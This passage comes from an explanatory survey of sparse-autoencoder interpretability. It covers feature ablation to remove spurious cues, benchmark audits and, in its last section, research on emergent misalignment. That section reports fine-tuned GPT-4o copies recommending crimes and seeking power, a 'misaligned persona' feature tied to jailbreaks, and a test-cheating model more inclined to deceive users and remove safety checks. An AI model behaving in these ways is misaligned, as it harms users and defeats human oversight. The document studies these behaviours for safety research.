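4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the original training data with those features still at zero.

The last step, retraining the classifier on the same data that caused the bias, works only if the ablation has removed the cue so thoroughly that the classifier can't learn it again. Retraining therefore also tests whether the person found all the features that matter.

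### Professors and nurses

The biographies come from the public dataset Bias in Bios. Marks and colleagues averaged the residual-stream vectors from the second-to-last layer of Pythia-70M over all the tokens of each biography, then trained a linear classifier on these averages. The training set held only male professors and female nurses, while the test set held equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

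The circuit contained 67 features. For each one, the team looked at the passages of general text that activated it most and the tokens whose probability changed most when they ablated it. They judged 55 features irrelevant, including one that responds to female-related words in biographies of women and makes words like "husband" and "née" more likely. The features they kept include one that responds to "nurse" and "RN" (registered nurse). They used no labelled biographies beyond the biased training set.

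To read the results, it helps to split the test set in two. Let $a$ be the classifier's accuracy on the groups it trained on, male professors and female nurses, and let $c$ be its accuracy on female professors and male nurses. A correct answer about a male professor also matches his gender, as the training data defined it, but a correct answer about a female professor goes against hers. With four groups of equal size, this gives

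$$\text{profession}=\frac{a+c}{2},\qquad \text{gender}=\frac{a+(1-c)}{2}$$

If the classifier ignores gender and does equally well on both halves, then $a=c$ and the gender figure is 50%, which is the goal. A figure of 0% would be as bad as 100%. A classifier that called everyone a nurse would also score 50%, so the gender figure means little without the profession figure.

The same equations give $c=\text{profession}-\text{gender}+\tfrac12$. The table's last column shows this calculated value. "Worst group" is the lowest profession accuracy among the four groups. All figures are percentages.

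| Method | Profession | Gender | Worst group | Average of the two unseen groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 24.5 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 | 73.2 |
| Neuron skyline | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 | 52.3 |
| Feature skyline | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 84.2 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 84.5 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 91.1 |
| Oracle | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 93.6 |

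The original classifier was right about 99.3% of the people in the groups it trained on and 24.5% of the people in the other groups. Ablating 55 features raised its accuracy on the other groups to 84.5% and lowered its accuracy on the training groups to 92.5%. Retraining didn't bring the bias back, and the retrained classifier did almost as well as the oracle, which trained on correctly labelled examples from all four groups.

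The concept bottleneck method does not use a dictionary. Its classifier's only inputs are the similarities between a biography's vector and the vectors of 20 keywords, such as "hospital" and "tenure". It did much better than the original classifier but worse than SHIFT.

### What the skylines knew

A skyline is a comparison method that uses information the method being tested isn't allowed to have. For the feature skyline, Marks and colleagues used the balanced set's gender labels to find the 55 features in the circuit that contributed most to predicting gender, and set them to zero. SHIFT matched the skyline's profession accuracy without those labels, which they take as evidence that the human judgements were good.

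SHIFT also appears to beat the feature skyline on the worst group, but the skyline's figures are inconsistent. If the two unseen groups average 84.2% and one of them is at 62.9%, the other would have to be at 105.5%. The same kind of contradiction arises if the worst group is one of the familiar groups. Either the balanced set wasn't quite balanced or one of the numbers is wrong, so the 62.9% is best left out of the comparison.

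The match is also less impressive than it sounds, because any two selections of 55 features from the circuit's 67 share at least 43. The team later found that ablating the same number of random features had almost no effect, which shows that the circuit matters, but drawing 55 at random from the circuit would have been a better test of human judgement. The judges were also the researchers who had planted the cue, so the experiment doesn't show that someone who didn't suspect gender bias would have picked it out.

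Marks and colleagues also tried SHIFT with neurons, but gave up at the second step because they could interpret essentially none of the neurons in the circuit. One neuron seemed to respond to the beginnings and ends of sentences, and to any token containing capital letters or numbers. They could not tell whether this was related to gender or profession. In their ratings, the 30 features with the largest effects on this classifier averaged 81.5 out of 100 for interpretability, while the corresponding neurons averaged 36.0.

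In the neuron skyline, 55 neurons are chosen using the balanced set's labels instead of human judgement. It still did much worse than SHIFT. The team's explanation is that the neurons most involved in predicting gender also help predict profession, as one would expect of polysemantic units.

One problem with this comparison is that the team set features to zero but neurons to their average values, though this probably didn't disadvantage the neurons. A feature is zero on most tokens anyway, whereas a neuron may never be near zero, so zeroing it could disrupt the model more. Ablating 55 of each is a bigger problem, because in the agreement experiment it took many more neurons than features to account for the same behaviour. With 55 neurons ablated, the classifier was still right about 98.7% of the people in the familiar groups and only 52.3% of the others. It seems the classifier still had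 access to gender, so the skyline may have removed too little.

As in the agreement experiment, the neurons did not include MLP activations. So this experiment gives a practical reason to prefer features over arbitrary coordinates, but it doesn't show whether MLP activations would have worked.

### The same repair in a larger model

The team first ran the experiment on one small model, then repeated it on Gemma-2-2B, which has about 2 billion parameters, using dictionaries published by Google DeepMind. This time they chose the layer where the original classifier generalised worst, to leave the most room for improvement. They judged 43 of the circuit's 46 features irrelevant.

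Ablation did more damage here. Gender accuracy fell from 81.9% to 51.5%, close to ideal, but profession accuracy rose only from 67.7% to 76.0%, and the worst group reached just 50.0%. By the same calculation as before, accuracy on the groups the classifier had trained on fell from 99.6% to 77.5%. Some of that loss was unavoidable, because the classifier had been using gender to classify those people correctly. The concept bottleneck, which needs no dictionary, reached 90.2% on profession and 86.7% on the worst group.

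Retraining then raised SHIFT's accuracy to 95.0% on profession and 92.9% on the worst group, almost the same as the oracle, while its accuracy on gender was 52.4%. So the vectors still contained the information about profession after the ablation, but the old classifier was no longer using it properly. Retraining only modestly improved the results for Pythia-70M, but the method depended on it for Gemma-2-2B.

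The Gemma dictionaries also contained features that are active mainly on the token that marks the start of a text. These can have large effects on the output, but the team left them alone because SHIFT requires a person to recognise what a feature represents, and they couldn't interpret these.

### Dictionaries trained for the subject

SHIFT also depends on the dictionary having a feature for the cue, and general dictionaries often lack features for rare concepts. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, tried to fix this by training dictionaries further on text about the relevant subject. They started from five biographies, used a search model to retrieve 8 million tokens of similar text from Pythia's training data, and trained every dictionary on that text for one more pass. On the same classifier, 908 features of the specialised dictionaries were active above a small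 threshold, compared with 602 of the general ones.

They also ran what they call a compression experiment, keeping only the first 4,096 of each dictionary's 32,768 features to imitate a general dictionary that has missed much of the subject. They then gave the reduced dictionaries the same extra training. The table shows percentages before retraining, except in the last column.

| Dictionary | Profession | Gender | Worst group | Worst group after retraining |
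|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, full width | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 89.0 |
| Specialised, full width | 90.2 | 53.4 | 88.5 | 89.5 |
| General, one eighth of the width | 80.5 | 68.2 | 48.6 | 57.1 |
| Specialised, one eighth of the width | 89.6 | 52.2 | 78.8 | 88.5 |

The rise from 76.0% to 88.5% is the paper's headline result, but its size is doubtful. Muhamed and colleagues chose features using the labels of the balanced set, as in the feature skyline, rather than human judgement, and tried every number of features from 1 to 200. Yet their figures for the general dictionary are identical, to the last digit, to those Marks and colleagues got from human judgement. If they reused those figures, the two rows differ in how the features were chosen as well as in the dictionary. The 88.5% is also slightly higher than is possible on a balanced set. The other figures in its row imply an average of 86.8%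 for the two unseen groups, and the worst group's accuracy can't exceed that average. Once the classifier is retrained, the advantage shrinks to half a point.

The narrow dictionaries allow a cleaner comparison, and the gain there is much larger. They also show how SHIFT fails when features are missing. With seven eighths of the general features gone, the gender figure was 68.2% after ablation and 68.8% after retraining. The information those features had represented was now in the error term, which SHIFT doesn't change, so the retrained classifier could presumably still use gender information from it. Extra training on 8 million tokens fixed most of this problem.

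### Deleting the words instead

A more basic doubt is whether the biographies task needed this method, because many features in the Pythia circuit just detect gendered pronouns or names. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, splits the 55 ablated features into two groups. Ten belong to the dictionary for the embedding, the vector a token has before any layer processes it, and the other 45 come from later in the model.

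Ablating only the 10 embedding features gave 85.6% accuracy on profession and 72.3% on the worst group, nearly as good as ablating all 55. Ablating only the other 45 gave 84% and 58.5%. Most of the benefit therefore came from features that can respond only to individual tokens.

The same effect is possible without a dictionary. The post describes a new classifier trained on the biased set, using vectors from an early layer, after pronouns and gendered titles were deleted from the biographies. Its accuracy was 93.7% on profession and 89.2% on the worst group, about the same as SHIFT with retraining. At the layer Marks and colleagues used, profession accuracy was lower, at 86.5%. A classifier using only another model's embeddings reached 92.7%, so the task hardly needs a language model.

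*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* concludes that the dataset is too easy, and does not call SHIFT a bad method. In the comments, one reader accepts the criticism but points out that the ablation removed the gender information thoroughly enough for the effect to survive retraining, which wasn't guaranteed. Still, the ablation didn't beat a simple baseline, and it may only work where deleting words would work too. The same reader thinks the evidence that SHIFT works more generally is very weak. One advantage of SHIFT is that it can expose a cue nobody had noticed, whereas deleting words requires knowing the cue first. The researchers already knew the cue in this experiment, so they didn't test that advantage.

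Later work has used other datasets, often with an automated version of SHIFT. In the version in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a classifier trained to detect the cue selects the features to ablate.

### Biases in a model's own answers

Another commenter on the post objects to removing gender information at all, because a model that loses it may also lose the ability to notice when gender matters. SHIFT limits this damage because it ablates the features only while the model serves as a classifier. The objection is stronger if the language model itself runs with the features removed.

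In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) ablated selected features in Gemma-2-9B. This reduced the model's stereotyped links between demographic groups and names, professions and levels of education, without making it worse at recognising the groups.

They chose features either by attribution or by correlation. Ablating the features with high attribution reduced stereotypes about race, gender and profession while preserving the model's ability to recognise names. For bias about education, ablating the correlated features worked better. This result counts slightly against the argument that one should always score features by intervention. Perhaps no single score locates every kind of bias, in which case it would make sense to try several, as programmers do with suspiciousness formulas.

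### Image models

The CLIP model places images and captions in the same vector space, so it can label a photograph by finding the closest description. It can also pick up spurious cues, for instance using the background to decide what kind of bird is in a photograph.

*Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) describes a way of removing such cues that needs no human judge. It splits the training images into those with the cue, $D_A$, and those without, $D_{\bar A}$, and selects feature $j$ if

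$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_A}[f_j(x)]>\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\bar A}}[f_j(x)]+\tau$$

In words, the feature's average activation must be at least $\tau$ higher when the cue is present than when it is absent. The method then sets the selected features to zero, one layer at a time.

This score measures correlation, so it would fail on the biographies, where every woman is a nurse. A feature for hospitals would be more active on the women and would be removed along with the gender features. The method works only if the images at least partly separate the cue from the task. Even then, some useful features may score above $\tau$ and be removed, and a lower $\tau$ removes more of them. The paper searches over values of $\tau$ from $10^{-6}$ to 1 and uses a 4% cutoff to keep gains for the worst group from hurting the other groups too much.

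This kind of repair can also be done without an autoencoder. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) breaks CLIP's 512-dimensional image vectors into 50 concepts, finds the spurious ones by comparing them with text descriptions, and rebuilds the vectors without them. On Waterbirds, a standard test with birds against misleading backgrounds, this improved worst-group accuracy by 22.6% and narrowed the accuracy gap by 17.8%. On iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs, accuracy rose from 6.23% to 18.8%, which is still low.

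Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, used a sparse autoencoder to permanently edit the weights of image classifiers. His results show how suppressing a feature with several uses can affect the intended task, although he wasn't removing a known cue. One feature responded to towers and was active on both churches and old, column-shaped petrol pumps. Suppressing it lowered accuracy on petrol pumps but hardly affected churches, probably because churches have other recognisable parts, such as steeples and stained glass. It also slightly raised accuracy on chain saws, which have no obvious connection to towers. Someone who suppressed the feature because they reasonably judged "tower" irrelevant to petrol pumps would have made the classifier worse at recognising them.

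The edit itself is blunter than subtracting a feature. If $c_j$ is the $j$-th coordinate of the feature's direction, the method changes each final-layer weight $w_{ij}$ to

$$w'_{ij}=w_{ij}\cdot\max(0,\,1-\alpha|c_j|)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. A feature decides where to edit, but what changes is the weight on each coordinate, and this affects every concept that uses that coordinate. In the example of three concepts in two dimensions, suppose the classifier has one class per concept and uses the concept's direction as the weights. Suppressing concept 2 with $\alpha=1$ lowers its class score from 1 to about 0.23. Concept 3's score falls by exactly the same amount, because the two directions differ only in a sign, which the absolute value discards.

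Flovik found that suppressing the main church feature brought accuracy on churches close to zero with minimal effects on other classes. The side effects were somewhat larger on CIFAR-100, which has many more classes that share features. A version of ROME adapted to images suppressed a class about as well, and so did steering with the same features while the model runs.

### Reward models

A reward model scores a language model's answers during training, so the language model can pick up any spurious cue the reward model relies on. For example, if the reward model gives flattering answers extra points, the language model learns to flatter. Marks and colleagues suggested finding the features with the most influence on a reward model and ablating the irrelevant ones. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* reported no known attempt to do this when it appeared.

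A reward model that confuses agreement with correctness would be a much better test than the biographies. Deleting "he" and "she" removes most of the gender from a biography, but deleting a short list of words would not stop the reward model's confusion. The sparse autoencoder would need separate features for agreement and correctness, and a person would have to tell those features apart.

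## Scoring the removal of spurious cues automatically

SHIFT needs a person to read every feature in the circuit, which is fine for repairing one classifier but far too slow for comparing hundreds of dictionaries. In 2024 researchers were proposing many new kinds of sparse autoencoder and comparing them mostly on sparsity and reconstruction error, but a dictionary can score well on both without separating one concept from another. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, turned SHIFT into a test of the dictionary. If ablating a few gender features repairs the classifier, the dictionary presumably represents gender separately from profession.

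### Replacing the person

They tried two substitutes for the human judge. In one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet read the five passages that most activated a feature and the five tokens the feature most promoted, then rated from 0 to 4 how closely the feature was related to each concept. The method ablated only features rated as unrelated to the intended task. The team tuned the prompt on 60 hand-labelled examples. Agreement with human judgments reached a Cohen's $\kappa$ of 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the model was a fairly rough substitute for a human judge.

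The other substitute needs no judge. It trains a second linear classifier, or probe, to predict the spurious cue itself, and scores each feature by its contribution to that prediction:

$$I_i=(d_i\cdot p)\,(\bar f_i^{\,+}-\bar f_i^{\,-})$$

Here $p$ is the probe's weight vector, and $\bar f_i^{\,+}$ and $\bar f_i^{\,-}$ are the feature's average activations with and without the cue. This is attribution patching again, but the probe is linear and is applied directly to the vector, so the estimated effect on the probe's raw score is exact.

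Across dictionaries, scores before and after the language-model filter correlated at $r=0.81$. The filter therefore has little effect on which dictionaries score highest, and the later benchmark dropped it. But the correlation doesn't show that the probe picks the features a person would pick. Like the feature skyline of Marks and colleagues, the probe needs gender labels, whereas SHIFT does not. The automated test measures whether a dictionary has concentrated the cue in a few features, but not whether a person could have recognised those features.

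### The two scores

Spurious Correlation Removal, or SCR, is the share of the lost accuracy that ablation recovers:

$$\mathrm{SCR}=\frac{A_{\text{abl}}-A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}}-A_{\text{base}}}$$

$A_{\text{base}}$ is the biased classifier's accuracy on balanced data, $A_{\text{abl}}$ is its accuracy after the ablation, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained without the bias. SHIFT scores $(88.5-61.9)/(93.0-61.9)=0.86$ and the neuron skyline scores 0.44, based on the published profession accuracies for Pythia-70M.

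The benchmark ablates a fixed number of features, $N$, and never retrains the classifier. This matters a lot for Gemma-2-2B, where most of SHIFT's gain came from retraining. Ablation alone raised accuracy on profession from 67.7% to 76.0%. If the oracle's accuracy was about 95%, the SCR score would be only 0.3, even though the repair was almost perfect after retraining.

The score also becomes unstable if the classifier never learned the cue, because the denominator is then close to zero. In the Pythia example, one percentage point of accuracy changes SCR by 0.03. If the biased classifier were only two points below the oracle, one point would change SCR by 0.5. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) dropped SCR because the three image models it tested had not learned the misleading backgrounds in Waterbirds, which left the score too noisy to use.

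Karvonen and colleagues found that their biased classifiers on Gemma-2-2B relied mainly on profession rather than gender, the intended cue, so they ablated profession and measured the improvement on gender. For professors and nurses, the best dictionary raised accuracy on gender from 64% to 83%. This is a reasonable test of whether a dictionary separates the two concepts, but the ablation would not be a desirable repair.

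Targeted Probe Perturbation, or TPP, needs no biased training set. It takes texts in several classes, such as the biographies of accountants, architects, attorneys, dentists and filmmakers, and trains one probe per class. Let $A_j$ be the accuracy of the probe for class $j$, and $A_{i,j}$ its accuracy after ablating the features selected for class $i$. Written as drops in accuracy, the score is

$$\mathrm{TPP}=\operatorname*{mean}_{i}\,(A_i-A_{i,i})-\operatorname*{mean}_{i\neq j}\,(A_j-A_{i,j})$$

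Suppose ablating the dentist features lowers the dentist probe's accuracy from 95% to 75% and the other probes' accuracy by 3 points on average. The dentist class then contributes $0.20-0.03=0.17$ to TPP. SCR tests whether the dictionary separates two quite different concepts, whereas TPP tests whether it separates concepts of the same kind. TPP also works on any dataset with several classes. The 2024 version used the largest drops instead of the averages.

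### Which dictionaries scored best

In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) included both scores in a suite of eight and applied the suite to more than 200 dictionaries of seven types. They trained these on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, with widths of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 features. For SCR, they used four pairs of professions with gender as the cue, and four pairs of product categories with review sentiment as the cue. For their main results, they ablated 20 features, few enough for a person to inspect.

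On Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka dictionaries did best on both SCR and TPP at the usual sparsity levels of roughly 40 to 200 active features. A Matryoshka dictionary has to reconstruct the vector from its first features alone, then from a larger group, and finally from all of them, which encourages it to put general concepts first. These dictionaries reconstructed the vectors slightly worse than TopK ones, so choosing by reconstruction error would have missed them. The original ReLU dictionaries did worse than all the others on both scores.

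Making a dictionary wider usually lowered SCR, except for the Matryoshka type. This is probably because of feature splitting, in which a wide dictionary replaces one general feature with several narrow ones, so ablating 20 features removes less of the concept. SCR was highest at moderate sparsity, but TPP was highest with more than 400 active features, well above the range that people usually find interpretable.

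Early results already gave reasons for caution. The Matryoshka advantage on SCR did not appear on Pythia-160M, which Karvonen and colleagues attribute to the smaller model's weaker representations of the concepts. The ranking was stable for 5 to 50 ablated features but not for 500. Dictionaries trained on a Pythia-1B with random weights got higher TPP scores than those trained on the real model. The team warns that these scores aren't comparable, because probes on the random model start from a much lower accuracy.

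### Repeating the test on one dictionary

Chanin, who had helped build SAEBench, audited its scores in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026). He first ran each test five times on one published 65,000-feature dictionary for Gemma-2-2B, changing only the random seed, so any difference between the runs was noise in the test.

With 10 ablated features, SCR averaged 0.174 with a standard deviation of 0.008, or 4.4% of the average. With 500 features, the standard deviation was 6.2% of the average. TPP was much noisier at moderate settings. With 50 features, it averaged 0.094 with a standard deviation of 0.021, or 23% of the average. Chanin calculates that two dictionaries tested once each would have to differ by 0.083 on that score, with one scoring nearly twice as high as the other, before anyone could be 95% confident that the difference was real.

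Noise is a smaller problem in SCR. With the 20 features that SAEBench used, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 0.03 on a score of 0.26. SAEBench reported margins of 30–40% for Matryoshka dictionaries, which are too large for this source of noise alone to explain.

### Scores that fall with training

Chanin then trained four dictionaries, two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka, on 1.5 billion tokens each and tested them at intervals during training. (BatchTopK fixes the average number of active features over a batch, instead of the number for each token.) Reconstruction and most of the other scores kept improving. But with 50 or more ablated features, SCR and TPP both fell for all four dictionaries. At the standard setting of 10 ablated features, SCR still fell for both BatchTopK dictionaries, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens.

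Chanin takes the decline at 500 features to imply that an untrained dictionary is better than a trained one, which is clearly wrong. In a separate check at 10 features, however, a dictionary with random weights got an SCR of about zero, while the trained one got 0.21. The 2024 experiments also found that SCR rose during training, with 85% of the final score reached in the first 20 million tokens. Chanin's slopes leave out the first 100 million tokens, so both findings could be right if the score rises quickly at first and then slowly declines.

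A falling score might also reflect a real change in the dictionary. If training gradually splits gender into narrower features, ablating a fixed number of features would remove less of it, even if the dictionary were improving in other ways. SCR would then be a fair measure of how well those ablations work but a poor measure of the dictionary's overall quality.

Most researchers want to compare dictionaries that are more alike than these four. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka type from three random seeds each. With 10 ablated features, the choice of variant accounted for 9% of the variance in SCR, the training seed for 45%, and fluctuation between checkpoints for the rest. A different variant scored highest for each seed, although Chanin notes that this would happen by chance 38% of the time.

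### Data with known features

None of this shows what a good dictionary would score, because nobody knows the true features of a language model. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) avoids this problem by generating artificial activation vectors from 16,384 known feature directions in 768 dimensions. For each vector, the generator selects the active features, draws a strength for each, and adds up their directions, each scaled by its strength. Some features are much more common than others. Most features belong to trees, where a feature can be active only if its parent is, as "dog" requires "animal". At most one child of each parent is active at a time.

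They then train a dictionary of 4,096 features on these vectors and compare the learned features with the true ones. One measure pairs each learned direction with a different true direction and averages the cosine similarities. The other, an F1 score, checks whether a learned feature is active on the same inputs as its closest true feature. No type of dictionary recovered all the true features, and the best, again Matryoshka, peaked at an F1 of about 0.88. Part of the shortfall is unavoidable because 4,096 features can't represent 16,384 true features separately, but dictionaries for real models are presumably too narrow as well.

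The artificial data also showed that reconstruction is an unreliable measure of whether a dictionary has found the true features. Matching-pursuit dictionaries, which choose features one after another with a small search, reconstructed the vectors best but matched the true features poorly. As the directions overlapped more, their reconstruction improved while their match to the true features got worse. This supports Bricken and colleagues' earlier concern that encoders can be too powerful. Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, found an even larger gap between reconstruction and feature recovery in their own synthetic test, where three of four autoencoder types recovered only 7–9% of the true features while explaining about 71% of the variance.

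For the audit, Chanin trained 35 dictionaries on the synthetic vectors and built artificial versions of SCR and TPP. The table gives the rank correlation between each score and the average cosine similarity to the true directions. A good score would have a correlation close to 1 for the features a dictionary should have learned and near 0 for those too rare to fit into it.

| Score | 10 ablated | 100 ablated | 500 ablated |
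|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | +0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |
| TPP, features the dictionary should have | −0.03 | +0.46 | +0.60 |
| TPP, features too rare to fit | +0.42 | +0.75 | +0.71 |

SCR is informative with 10 ablations, but with 500 the better dictionaries tend to score lower. TPP improves with more ablations, but it tracks quality more closely on the features intended as a control than on the features a dictionary should have. On the latter, its correlation with the F1 measure is negative at all three settings.

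Chanin also tested a perfect dictionary, with true directions and true activations. With 10 ablations, 11 of the 35 trained dictionaries got a higher SCR than the perfect one. He doesn't explain why, but the fixed number of ablations is a likely cause. If the cue is a single feature, the perfect dictionary removes it with one ablation, and the other nine can only remove something else. With 500 ablations, the collateral damage is far greater. A dictionary that spreads the cue over many features can use more of the ablations to remove it.

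Even the result for 10 ablations may not carry over to other data. When Chanin changed how often the synthetic features were active and how much their strengths varied, SCR's correlation with quality ranged from +0.90 to −0.10. He considers this range too large to be explained by noise in the tasks. But each variant had only five trained dictionaries, and with five items, a correlation of 0.90 means that one neighbouring pair is in the wrong order. Chance could therefore account for much of the range. The synthetic data also represents every concept as a straight direction, which may not be true of real models.

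### Ranking dictionaries and repairing classifiers

Chanin recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP to evaluate dictionaries. The evidence supports this for TPP, for SCR with many ablations, and for any comparison between similar dictionaries. SCR with a few ablations can probably still distinguish very different types of dictionaries.

This doesn't show that ablation guided by a person fails. A rank correlation only compares dictionaries with each other, so it would be the same whether they all repaired the classifier well or all repaired it badly. A person using SHIFT also isn't limited to a fixed number of features. They can stop once the features that look like gender are gone and then retrain the classifier, but the benchmark tests neither step.

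The accuracies are better evidence about repair than the rankings. In their 2024 experiments on professors and nurses, Karvonen and colleagues raised Pythia-70M's accuracy on profession from 59% to 90% with one TopK dictionary at a single layer. Older dictionaries at many places in the model reached 88%. Results were weaker on Gemma-2-2B. In Chanin's repeated runs, the dictionary with 65,000 features never averaged more than 0.36 on SCR, however many features he ablated, and a narrower one peaked at 0.41. Automatic ablation without retraining therefore recovered well under half of the lost accuracy on that model.

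The audit does undermine claims that a new training method makes such repairs easier when those claims rest on a small gain in SCR. Papers still use the score this way. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports higher SCR than standard training at every sparsity level on Pythia-160M, but on Gemma-2-2B only above about 110 active features. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) uses both SCR and TPP, with 2 to 100 ablated features.

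Giving up the two scores has a drawback, because they test something that many of the steadier scores don't. Chanin took a working dictionary and shuffled its directions among the features, leaving the activations unchanged. Ablating a feature would then subtract the wrong direction, so the dictionary was useless for repair. SCR dropped from 0.208 to about zero, and TPP from 0.046 to 0.004. The score he found most reliable, which comes from small classifiers trained on the activations, didn't change, and neither did the automated interpretability score. RAVEL, a test of whether one can change a single fact about a city or person without changing the others, did detect the damage. Its main score varied by only 0.2% between runs, which makes it a promising replacement, but it needs a real language model, so Chanin couldn't check it against known features.

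## Finding the features behind misaligned answers

Marks and colleagues could name the flaw in their classifier because they had put it there, but some flaws in language models are harder to name. In 2025, Betley and other researchers found that training GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. They called this emergent misalignment. The training set contained 6,000 programming requests, each answered with vulnerable code. A feature for insecure code, which someone who knew only the training data might look for, would hardly explain why the model had started recommending crimes.

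Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect and looked for the features behind it. They first showed that the effect isn't limited to code. They used GPT-4o to write bad advice on eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set. (Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on a small dataset.) They then asked each copy 44 questions. A second model counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or encouraged illegal or unethical acts.

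In one comparison, eight models trained on bad advice gave misaligned answers 56–71% of the time. The model trained on insecure code did so 20% of the time, and the original GPT-4o never did. Fine-tuning on correct answers did not cause misaligned answers. In an example from OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a user who needed money quickly asked the model trained on bad car advice for ten ideas, and the first three were to rob a bank, start a Ponzi scheme and counterfeit money.

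### Comparing features before and after fine-tuning

The original model behaves well and the fine-tuned one does not, so the cause should be somewhere in the difference between them. Wang and colleagues used a dictionary of 2.1 million features, trained on the residual stream at the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, the version before any training as a chat assistant. They chose the base model because they suspected that the concepts behind the broad misbehaviour had formed by then. They used the same dictionary for every fine-tuned model, so each feature number always refers to the same direction.

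The search has four steps.

1. Run the original model $M$ and the fine-tuned model $M_D$ on the 44 questions, and average each feature's activation over the tokens. The change in feature $i$ is $\Delta_i=\bar f_i(M_D)-\bar f_i(M)$.
2. Rank the features by this change and keep the 1,000 that increased most.
3. Steer with each of them by adding a multiple of its direction to the activation vector at every token, $x'=x+\alpha d_i$, and grade the answers. A positive $\alpha$ should make the original model misbehave, and a negative $\alpha$ should make the fine-tuned model behave.
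4. Interpret the features that pass, mainly by reading the text that activates them most.

Steering too hard turns any answer into nonsense, so the team adjusted $\alpha$ for each feature to keep incoherent answers at or below 10%. They identified the ten features that control misalignment most strongly.

They numbered the features by rank in step 2, so the numbers show how well the size of the change predicted the effect of steering. The ten were 10, 31, 55, 89, 249, 269, 274, 340, 401 and 573, which excludes the nine features that increased most. Since the team steered only with the top 1,000, they would have missed any effective feature that ranked lower.

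### The misaligned persona feature

Feature 10 had the largest effect. In ordinary text it responds most to quotations from morally questionable people, such as a war criminal joking about air raids or a villain in fan fiction. In chats it responds to jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training), especially those that ask the model to play a character. Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" feature, and OpenAI calls it the "misaligned persona" feature.

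Steering the original GPT-4o with this feature made 57% of its answers misaligned, about as many as training on bad advice did. The next two features, for sarcastic bad advice and for satire, reached 43% and 38%, and the last five stayed below 10%. Several of the ten relate to sarcasm. Their directions are more similar than those of random features, but they aren't duplicates.

Steering in the opposite direction reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. It almost eliminated misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but more remained in the one trained on bad legal advice.

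The feature's activation also rose more in every misaligned model the team examined than in any aligned one. The selection method partly explains this, since the team ranked features by their average increase in nine of the misaligned models. The models trained on subtly wrong advice are a fairer test because the ranking didn't use them, and the feature also distinguished those from the aligned models.

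The feature's activation can also rise before any misbehaviour appears. The team mixed good and bad examples in different proportions. With only 5% bad data, activation rose substantially while the misalignment score was still 0%. Mild misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. A GPT-4o trained to cheat on programming tests also scored 0% on the 44 questions, yet the feature was more active than in a model trained not to cheat. On other tests, the cheating model was more inclined to deceive users and remove safety checks.

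Wang and colleagues suggest using the feature as an early warning, which seems reasonable, but their results show that it can be more active than usual in a model that answers all 44 questions acceptably. It also misses some bad answers. Fine-tuning on certain human-written datasets made GPT-4o slightly incoherent and slightly misaligned, yet the feature's activation barely changed. The team thinks this is a different phenomenon, in which garbled answers happen to read as malicious.

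### Producing a behaviour and causing it

Steering shows that a feature can produce a behaviour, but not that it did so in the fine-tuned model, even when steering works in both directions.

Suppose a model misbehaves whenever two activations, $p$ and $q$, sum to more than $\tfrac12$. Both are 0 in the original model, and fine-tuning raises only $q$, to 1. Adding 1 to $p$ makes the original model misbehave, and subtracting 1 from $p$ makes the fine-tuned model behave. Both steering tests therefore wrongly implicate $p$, which was 0 in both models before steering. Setting $p$ to zero in the fine-tuned model would reveal the mistake, because the model would still misbehave.

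The toxic persona feature is a better candidate than $p$, because its activation did rise. To see why fine-tuning might raise it, Wang and colleagues steered the original GPT-4o with the feature and measured how well the steered model predicted the training examples. Its loss fell on all the sets of bad advice and rose on almost all the sets of good advice. Training on bad advice therefore favors activating this feature, even if nothing else in the model changes. The change in loss also helped separate bad advice from good, scoring 0.82 on single examples, where 1 is perfect, and 0.91 when averaged over 6,000 examples.

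A separate experiment also supports the idea of a persona. The team used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, a reasoning model, for bad answers. In the reasoning it wrote before answering, the model sometimes described itself as a different character, in one case with a "bad boy persona". This evidence doesn't depend on how anyone labelled a feature, because the experiment didn't use a dictionary.

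The steered model is still quite different from the fine-tuned ones. Wang and colleagues tested both on a wider set of behaviours. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers for four of these, and the last column shows the range over eight models trained on bad advice.

| Behaviour | Steered with toxic persona | Steered with satire | Trained on bad advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommending illegal acts | 54 | 43 | 83–96 |
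| Seeking power | 68 | 78 | 59–79 |
| Getting facts wrong | 0 | 22 | 61–92 |
| Inventing facts | 16 | 81 | 98–100 |

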